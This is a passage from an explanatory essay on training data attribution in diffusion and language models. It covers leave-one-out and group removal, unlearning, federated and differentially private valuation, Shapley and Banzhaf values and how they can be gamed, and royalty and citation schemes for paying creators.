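This dilution does not explain why the radius still shrank when the removed fraction stayed the same. If 100,000 of the million values were 20, removing all of them would lower the mean by 1 again. But removing 100,000 values at random would hardly change the mean, because the remaining values would be similar to the removed ones. The constant-fraction result therefore suggests that in a large collection, the remaining images can supply most of what the removed ones supplied.

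In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed 40% of a model's training images at random and retrained it from scratch. Starting from the same noise, the new model produced images very similar to the original model's.

The choice of which pictures to remove made a large difference, though. For each of 20 generated images, an attribution method picked the 2% of the training data it rated most influential. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures, that is 1,000 pictures. The researchers removed all the selected pictures together, up to 40% of the data, and retrained the model. They compared the resulting changes with those from random removal on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means the targeted removal always changed an image more. Their own method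 scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on a collection of artworks and 0.76 on captioned photographs. Choosing training pictures by a common measure of visual similarity scored 0.66, 0.65 and 0.72. The generated images therefore depended on particular parts of the training data, but on many pictures at once.

### Whether no source is responsible

Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If this is true of every piece, he concludes, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. In Gifford's view, the models create new images and do not simply copy, and outputs that have "nothing to do with any individual piece of training data" raise questions about fair use and how authors are paid. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts would probably need other ways to decide whether a model had copied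 a work.

The first step of this argument fails when sources can replace one another. In the earlier example of one article on three websites, removing any one copy leaves the article in the collection. By Dai's reasoning, no copy affected whether the collection contained the article, even though removing all three would take it out. Lawyers have long faced the same problem with two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. The problem also arises without copies, as with the million values: removing any one has no noticeable effect on the mean, but the mean depends entirely on those values.

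The experiments support the narrower claim that no single source was necessary for most of the images. Dai and Gifford's earlier version uses an equally narrow definition, calling an image unattributable if nobody can attribute it to any single source. They list as a limitation that they did not remove several sources together. An artist who says "this image would look different without my work" would often be wrong, but a group of artists who say the same of their combined work might be right.

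The difference matters for Gifford's proposal that companies redesign their models to show that outputs do not derive from individual people or works. A developer could pass a test that removes one picture at a time by collecting two near copies of every picture. Either copy could then stand in for the other, but the model would depend on the artists' work as much as before.

### Removing sources together

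Adding up the scores of single examples does not reliably measure a group's effect, as clinic B's two records showed. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effect directly. The method briefly trains the finished model further so that it behaves as if it had been trained without the group, which is a form of machine unlearning. It then measures how much worse the altered model explains a generated image than the original does. A large difference means the group was important for that image.

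They tested the method on the object classes of CIFAR-10 and on artistic styles. It identified the most influential group more reliably than visual similarity or methods that score single images, and on CIFAR-10 it was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group. But each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, a far larger share than any one artist contributes to a commercial model's training data. For the artistic styles, the reference models all started from the same pretrained image generator, so they had still been trained on any examples of a style in the generator's original data.

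Unlearning only approximates removal. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) later made exact removal possible for whole sets of sources. The method keeps a shared base model fixed and trains a separate LoRA addition on each source's data. A fixed rule then combines the additions by their relevance to the prompt. Removing a source means deleting its addition and applying the rule to the rest. The result matches a model rebuilt without that source, provided neither the other additions nor the rule learned anything from that source's data. In the test with invented artists and characters, all 72 removals gave images identical to the rebuilt model's under each of seven combination rules.

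To test redundancy, the researchers gave two of the characters a "twin", a second source with nearly the same images. They asked the model for pictures of those characters and checked how often the right character appeared.

| Sources removed | Pictures showing the character |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One twin | 73% |
| The other twin | 76% |
| Both twins | 0% |

Two leave-one-out tests would have shown no effect from either source, although the character disappeared when both were removed. The model's loss on the original image, a finer measure, captured part of the effect. Removing one twin raised the loss by 0.0047 and removing the other raised it by 0.0046, while removing both raised it by 0.013, more than the two increases combined.

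The same experiment shows a weakness of the LDS. With the twins included, scores based on single removals had an LDS of 0.81, higher than any attribution method in the comparison, even though single removals don't show that the character depends on the pair. Murata and colleagues point out that the LDS measures how well scores predict the order of results across subsets, not whether each source gets its proper share of credit. Visual similarity had a much lower LDS, between 0.43 and 0.50, and gave most of its credit to sources unrelated to the prompt.

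The twins show that data can contribute even when removing it alone has no effect. They do not show how common such pairs are, because the researchers created them on purpose. The researchers also relied on an automatic judge to decide whether the character was present. Exact removal works only for the added sources, not for the data behind the base model or for an existing model that was trained on all its data together.

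### From images to text

MIT says it is an open question whether attribution decay also occurs in large language models. It seems likely for widely repeated facts, since the same fact may appear on thousands of pages in the training data, and removing one page would hardly change the model's output.

The average decay does not rule out strong dependence in particular cases, such as when a model learns from rare text. The language model BLOOM could only have learned to predict certain random codes from the pages that contained them, so removing those pages should remove that ability. The leaked Omni-Math questions could similarly raise a model's test score despite being a tiny part of the training set. Image models can also memorise individual pictures.

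Measuring the change is also harder for text than for images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as an image can. If a model always picks the most likely next word, a small change in its weights will often leave the answer unchanged, but a change just large enough to replace one word may alter everything after it. A leave-one-out test could then find no effect from a thousand documents and a large effect from the next, even if all of them had influenced the weights about equally. Comparing the probabilities of a fixed answer, as influence functions do, avoids these jumps.

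Developers could also build language models that allow a data source to be removed. FlexOLMo, an Ai2 project, trains a separate component, or expert, on each owner's data, and a router decides which experts to use for each token. Murata and colleagues find that the basic design meets their conditions for exact removal. But in the main version, the developers adjusted the router after combining the experts, using public text selected to resemble each owner's data. Deleting an expert from that version may therefore leave some of the influence of that owner's data in the router.

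## Dividing value among sources

Data owners who can withdraw their data from a model, as in the basic design of FlexOLMo, have bargaining power, but they still need a price. A common proposal is to pay each source according to what its data contributed. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* argues for crediting creators on practical grounds, because AI developers need good new data and creators will supply less of it without an incentive to take part.

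The argument for paying by contribution rests on four premises:

1. The payer knows who the sources are.
2. Someone can observe how much each source contributed.
3. One rule for dividing the value is the right one.
4. The rule gives stable results, so a source's share does not depend on accidents of the calculation.

The first premise holds if contributors sign a contract and deliver their own files, as the three clinics could. It often fails for web text, where deduplication may keep a scraper's copy of an article and discard the newspaper's. The other three premises can fail even when everyone knows who supplied the data.

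### Sums that hide their parts

Some systems hide individual contributions on purpose. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phones each train a shared model on their own records and send a server only the changes to the weights, which the server averages. Those changes can still reveal something about the records, so developers may add secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of the changes without access to the individual ones. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a practical version in 2017.

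Suppose clinic A has the number 5 and clinic B has the number 7. They agree on a secret random number *m*. Clinic A sends 5 + *m*, clinic B sends 7 − *m*, and the server adds the two messages:

(5 + *m*) + (7 − *m*) = 12

The server cannot work out the 5 or the 7 from the messages because it does not know *m*. Two participants are too few, however, since clinic A can subtract its own 5 from the total to learn clinic B's number. With more participants, each pair can share a mask of this kind.

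A leave-one-out test would defeat this protection, because the difference between the totals with and without a clinic is that clinic's figure.

Pejó and Biczók, in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, proposed a way to score participants without unmasking their individual updates. Only some participants take part in each round of training, so the server can compare how much the model improved in different rounds and adjust the scores of those who were present. The scores take many rounds to become informative, and they rank participants without putting a monetary value on their contributions. They also reduce privacy, because the server learns something about the quality of each participant's data.

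Another option is to put participants into groups, aggregate each group separately and score the groups. The members then have to share their group's payment by some other rule. If they share it equally, a member who sent random numbers gets as much as the rest. Smaller groups give more precise scores but hide their members less well.

Differential privacy limits what the published result can reveal. The publisher adds random noise, so that no single contributor can change the probability of any result by more than a fixed factor:

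P(result with the contributor) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without the contributor)

The same limit applies in the other direction. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and at ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. A reader who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that clinic C took part could be at most 52.5% sure either way after seeing the result.

This also means that adding clinic C can raise the expected value of the result by at most 10.5%, provided that value is never negative. The same limit applies to every other contributor, so the differences between them are small by design. A large group can still matter, since ten contributors together can multiply the expected value by up to *e*¹, or about 2.7.

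A trusted office could calculate everyone's share before adding the noise. But the payments can still reveal data, because each source's share depends on what the others supplied. In 2023 Jiachen Wang and colleagues designed a way to value records under differential privacy for a simple classifier that labels a new case according to the most similar old ones. If an office used these values to set payments, the payments would include some of the noise.

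### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing value is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It credits each source with the average value it adds across all the orders in which the sources could join.

If there are *n* sources, and *v*(*S*) is the value that a group *S* could produce without the others, the Shapley value of source *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

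The sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*, including the empty group. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before *i* in a random order, and the second is the value *i* adds to *S*.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the whole.
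- **Symmetry:** two sources that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy player:** a source that adds the same fixed amount to every group gets that amount, so one that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if the value has two parts, such as revenue from two countries, a source's share is the sum of its shares of the parts.

These are reasonable conditions, and the fact that no other rule meets all four is the best argument for the third premise.

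Unlike the leave-one-out test, the Shapley value also gives credit to sources that duplicate each other. Suppose two archives hold the same photographs, and a model trained on either archive, or on both, is worth 10. Removing one archive leaves the value at 10, so the leave-one-out test gives each archive 0, even though the model would be worth nothing if both were removed. The Shapley value averages what each archive adds over the two orders in which they can be added. Whichever archive comes first adds 10 and the other adds 0, so each gets 5.

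### Getting paid for copies

The second archive can increase its share by registering the same photographs nine times. The extra copies add no value, but the rule's symmetry axiom requires each of the ten identical files to receive an equal share of the 10. The archive with nine files therefore collects 9, and the other collects 1.

Duplicate registration is a realistic problem. *ARIA* (2026), a study of attribution in music, mentions a case in which the same songs reappeared under different listings despite weeks of reports.

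Several repairs would make copying unprofitable, at some cost:

| Rule | Archive with one file | Archive with nine files | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for each file | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Banzhaf value for each file | 0.02 | 0.18 | 9.80 |
| Shapley value, halved for every identical file | 0.002 | 0.018 | 9.98 |
| Shapley value for each owner | 5 | 5 | 0 |

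The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every group that a source could join. A file adds 10 only to the empty group, which is one of 512 possible groups of the other nine files, so its value is 10/512, or about 0.02. The second archive's nine files together earn about 0.18, whereas the archive would have received 5 without the extra copies. The first archive's payment also falls from 5 to 0.02, although its owner did nothing. If the payer scales up the payments to total 10 again, the second archive gets 9, as before.

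In 2019, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar proposed the idea behind the fourth row as part of a design for a data marketplace. Their rule pays a source less the more it resembles the other sources. Copying a competitor's data is therefore pointless as a way to earn money, but it can still hurt the competitor by lowering its payment. The rule would also pay less to a newspaper whose articles scrapers often copy, even if the scrapers weren't trying to get paid.

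Counting owners instead of files gives the most sensible result here, but the payer has to know who the owners are. An archive that registers under nine names will collect 9 again. Removing duplicates before dividing the value brings back the problem of deciding whose copy to keep. Both fixes therefore rely on the first premise.

### Choosing what to measure

The axioms describe how to divide a value but not how to measure it, and the choice of measure affects the shares. Suppose the health office values a group of clinics by the group's average reported stay, so that the three clinics together are worth 5. Clinic B then gets the largest Shapley share simply because its patients stayed longest.

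Valuing accuracy would be more sensible. Suppose the region's true average is five days, and each group scores 25 points minus the square of its error. Having no data scores 0, as if the office had guessed zero days. Clinic C now comes first, because its own average is exactly right.

The office might add that it would never publish a figure based on a single clinic, so a single clinic on its own is worth 0. With that change, clinic C comes last:

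| How the office measures value | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 18.3% | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy | 32.8% | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Accuracy, with at least two clinics | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.0% |

The last two rows differ by little more than a percentage point, but the order is reversed. Both have the same records and published average, and differ only in the value assigned to groups that never existed.

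*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) examines the same kind of choice in machine learning. It may be impossible to train a model on very few records, so someone has to decide what a tiny group is worth. One widely available program ignores groups of fewer than five records by default, whatever the data. Diehl and Wilson varied this cutoff from zero to a tenth of the data set and recalculated the Shapley values. In a set of credit records, the median record's payout could change by about five times the average payout, and some changed by as much as 15 times that average.

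A choice that looks purely technical can change how much each contributor is paid. For example, an analyst can score a model by its mean squared error or by the square root of that error. The two scores always rank models in the same order, but they give different Shapley values. Diehl and Wilson prove that a dishonest analyst can efficiently search many such options for the one that most favours a chosen group. Each option would be easy to defend, so the other contributors might never notice. Even an honest analyst cannot show that any one option is correct.

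The parties could agree on the measure before anyone calculates the shares. That would prevent the manipulation and may be enough for a contract. But the shares would be fair because the parties had agreed on how to calculate them, which is a weaker claim than saying that the calculation gives each source what it deserves.

### Unstable values

In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued the records in eight data sets under two common measures of a classifier, accuracy and the F1 score. Accuracy is the share of the classifier's answers that are right. The F1 score combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The researchers compared the two resulting rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

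| Data set | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

For the credit data, the records that were most valuable under one measure tended to be among the least valuable under the other. The Banzhaf value was much more stable on most data sets, though not on Pol. The Shapley value gives every size of group the same total weight, so very small groups strongly affect the result, and a model trained on a few records can behave erratically. The Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on medium-sized groups because there are many more of them.

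Banzhaf shares do not add up to the total value, so they are awkward for dividing a fixed sum. In many cases, though, they rank sources more stably than shares that satisfy the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to the total.

Even with the measure and the rule settled, the result can depend on the random numbers used in training. Wang and Jia valued 20 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection five times, changing only the seed, the starting number from which a program generates those random numbers. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the leave-one-out test, both close to the zero expected from random rankings. The scores also did not clearly separate the five pictures with wrong labels from the others.

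Training on each group several times and averaging the results can reduce the noise, but the Shapley value already requires a huge number of training runs. The experiment is also a hard case, because one picture among thousands has very little effect on a model. The values of whole archives should be more stable, since removing an archive changes the model more. Anyone planning to pay by such values could at least repeat the calculation with a few seeds first.

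### Exact values for database queries

Database queries avoid some of these problems because they have no random seed, and the value of a group of records can be the answer the query would give if the database held only those records. Setting the tags of all other records to 0 in a provenance expression removes those records and gives this answer. But the number of groups doubles with every record added, which makes the calculation difficult.

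In *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases*, Alizad and Milani (2025) give the example of a query that adds up the revenue from one customer's order. The order has four items worth 450, 594, 658 and 617.50 after discounts, for a total of 2,319.50. Six records contribute to this total: the four items, the order and the customer.

Shapley values are quicker to compute for a sum like this because each item can be handled separately. An item counts towards the total only if its order and customer are also present, so the Shapley value splits the item's revenue equally among those three records. The first item gets 150, while the order and the customer get about 773 each. The customer's record contains no prices, but it gets a third of the revenue because no item counts without it.

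The division also depends on the database's design. If the order's record had included the customer's details, each item would have depended on two records instead of three, and the four items would have received half of the revenue between them instead of a third. This makes no difference to a programmer looking for an error, but it would matter if different companies owned the tables.

Other totals are harder. Standke and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, identified which queries have an efficient method, assuming that no table occurs twice in a query. Their conditions depend on how the columns connect the tables. Columns are "hierarchical" if, for any two of them, the sets of tables containing them are either nested or don't overlap.

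| Result | Condition for an efficient method |
|---|---|
| Sum, count | The columns that the query drops before aggregating are hierarchical |
| Minimum, maximum, number of different values | All the columns are hierarchical |
| Average, median | All the columns are hierarchical, and there is a further limit on which columns the query may drop |

The result in the first row was already known from work in 2020, and the results in the other two rows settled questions that work had left open. The health office's join of `stays` and `clinics` meets all the conditions if the query keeps every joined record separate until it calculates the result. A database with tables of patients, doctors and visits can fail them. The patient number is in the patients and visits tables, and the doctor number is in the visits and doctors tables. These two sets of tables overlap, but neither contains the other.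 If a query keeps both numbers, the calculation is still efficient for the total cost of the visits, but not in general for the maximum.

These results concern the worst case. In *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering*, Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first practical method for queries with sums, counts, minimums and maximums. It saves time by treating interchangeable records as one and calculating the values of all records together. On queries without totals, it was up to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier method. Where exact calculation is too slow, Alizad and Milani's method estimates the values from a sample of groups. It favours groups with records from every table, because a group with no records from one of the tables adds nothing to the total.

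Exact values still depend on the query. Abramovich and colleagues ranked actors by their contribution to the answers to two queries about Quentin Tarantino's films. Brad Pitt ranked first for the query on whether Tarantino had a nomination for best director, and Samuel L. Jackson ranked first for the query on the highest revenue of any of the films. A studio would therefore have to choose a query before it could pay actors by their contribution to the database.

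### Royalties and flat fees

Music companies have the most experience dividing money among many rights holders. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposed extending royalties to AI with a system called Generative Content ID. The system would estimate how removing each training song would change a generated song, then pay the owners of the songs that influenced it. This requires reliable estimates of influence, but the average influence of any one item tends to shrink as the training set grows, as MIT reported for images.

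Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, asked how precise the estimates would have to be. They compared fixed fees with royalties that depend on an attribution score. Musicians usually prefer a steady income, so a noisy score is a cost to them even if it is right on average. A platform that cared only about profit would always offer a fixed fee, because it would have to compensate musicians for the extra risk of a royalty. If the platform or a regulator also wants pay to follow contribution, the best royalty rate is

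royalty rate = informativeness of the score ÷ the musician's aversion to risk

Informativeness is 0 for a score that is pure noise and 1 for a perfect score. The musician earns the rate on the revenue that the score assigns to them, plus a fixed fee.

Zhang and colleagues measured informativeness by fine-tuning a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then training 22 more versions, each without one artist. At most one of the 22 artists had a score precise enough for a royalty to be better than a fixed fee. For the median artist, the signal was about a twentieth as large as the noise. At the level of risk aversion in their main simulation, that ratio gives a royalty rate of about 2%, compared with 25% if the signal and the noise were equal.

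They also found that two attribution methods could rank the artists about equally well but produce scores that differed about 1,000-fold in size. Some artists had a positive score under one method and a negative score under the other, which no rescaling can fix. A difference in scale alone would not affect how a fixed pool of money is divided, as long as it was the same for every artist. In a second experiment, with written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, no artist's score was precise enough for royalties.

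Both experiments used small collections and fine-tuned models, so they do not measure the precision a company could achieve with its own system. Other evidence also raises doubts about attribution, however. *ARIA* found that some methods rank the training segments almost identically regardless of which piece of music they are meant to explain. Payments based on such a method would go to mostly the same musicians for every song. Complete Music Update (2026), a trade publication, noted a large gap between a headline about Sony's attribution technology and the findings of the underlying research paper.

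The company that pays can also influence the scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) showed in a small language model that authors' measured share can fall by 62.5% while the output still resembles their style. An independent auditor might not solve this problem, because the company trains the model that the auditor measures.

A flat fee for each work, as in the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, has none of these problems. In 2023, Adobe used simple counts to set the bonuses it paid contributors to its stock-image library, whose pictures it had used to train its Firefly image generator. Each bonus depended on the number of approved images a contributor had and the number of licences sold for them. Contributors can check these counts against their own records, but past sales are at best a rough guide to a picture's value in training.

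The main objection to flat fees is that they treat unequal contributions as equal. Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform terms tend to drive away artists with a distinctive style, who can earn more elsewhere and are the hardest to replace. Negotiating with each artist separately would help, though small rights holders have little bargaining power. Existing music royalties are inexact. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that they rely on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. Musicians accept them because the rules are workable and were negotiated, so an AI scheme may not need to be more precise.

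### Paying for use

A payer can avoid estimating influence if the system logs which works it uses to produce an answer or a song. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes MixAudio, a music generator that takes only recordings as input, with no text prompt. One recording guides the sound of each instrumental part, and a second can supply the harmony. The system logs which recordings it used for each part, so a payer can identify their owners without analysing the finished song.

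Using a recording does not prove that it influenced the output, so the researchers replaced the recordings and generated the parts again. When they replaced the recording that guides the sound, the new part's similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, about as high as the similarity between a part and its own guide. Replacing the harmony recording changed the harmony but left the sound almost unchanged. They also searched the output for copies of training music that was not in the log and found few.

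Kim and colleagues work for Neutune, the company that makes MixAudio, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. The log also leaves out the musicians whose recordings trained the generator; Neutune licensed that music separately. It is sensible to negotiate a price for training and pay for each logged use, but this works only for systems that take recordings as input.

Value can also be divided among news publishers when an AI system retrieves their articles to answer a question. The system has a record of which articles it fetched, and it can regenerate the answer without one of them. Three articles form only eight possible groups, so even exact Shapley values are practical to compute, but scoring every passage separately could take hundreds of reruns.

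Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, an article from July 2026 by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, describes three schemes of this general kind:

- Perplexity's Comet Plus pays publishers when people visit their content, when an answer cites it and when an AI agent acts on it. Publishers can count visits to their own sites, but they would presumably need Perplexity's records to check the rest.
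- Parallel's Index uses Shapley values to show writers what their content is worth to AI agents. Its results will depend on how Parallel measures the value of an answer.
- ProRata bases licensing and payment on attribution, but it has not published its methods, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy.

Publishers can also game payment by use. A publisher could write pages that agents tend to cite, or put the same report on several sites, much as the archive registered its photographs nine times. But the disputed events are logged, and an auditor can inspect a log more easily than a trained model's weights.

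### Credit without payment

A source may deserve credit even if nobody can say how much money it should get. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains that credit acknowledges the people who made the information and helps readers see where it comes from and decide whether to trust it. These purposes don't require calculating each source's share. If twelve web pages give the length of a river, an AI system can cite all twelve and give each full credit, but a single payment would have to be split among the publishers.

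Hardinges and Bejan argue that AI systems could already credit sources much more than they do. They cite a study by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading models with web search named no source. The best systems did much better, so the researchers blamed design choices as well as technical limits. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately.

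This optimism is more justified for retrieved articles than for training data. Hardinges and Bejan acknowledge that estimates of influence quickly become unreliable as models grow, and that an influential training example may have no author's name attached.

They also call attribution "necessary but insufficient". A reader who gets a full answer with a correct citation may never open the article, in which case a publisher that depends on advertising earns nothing from the citation.
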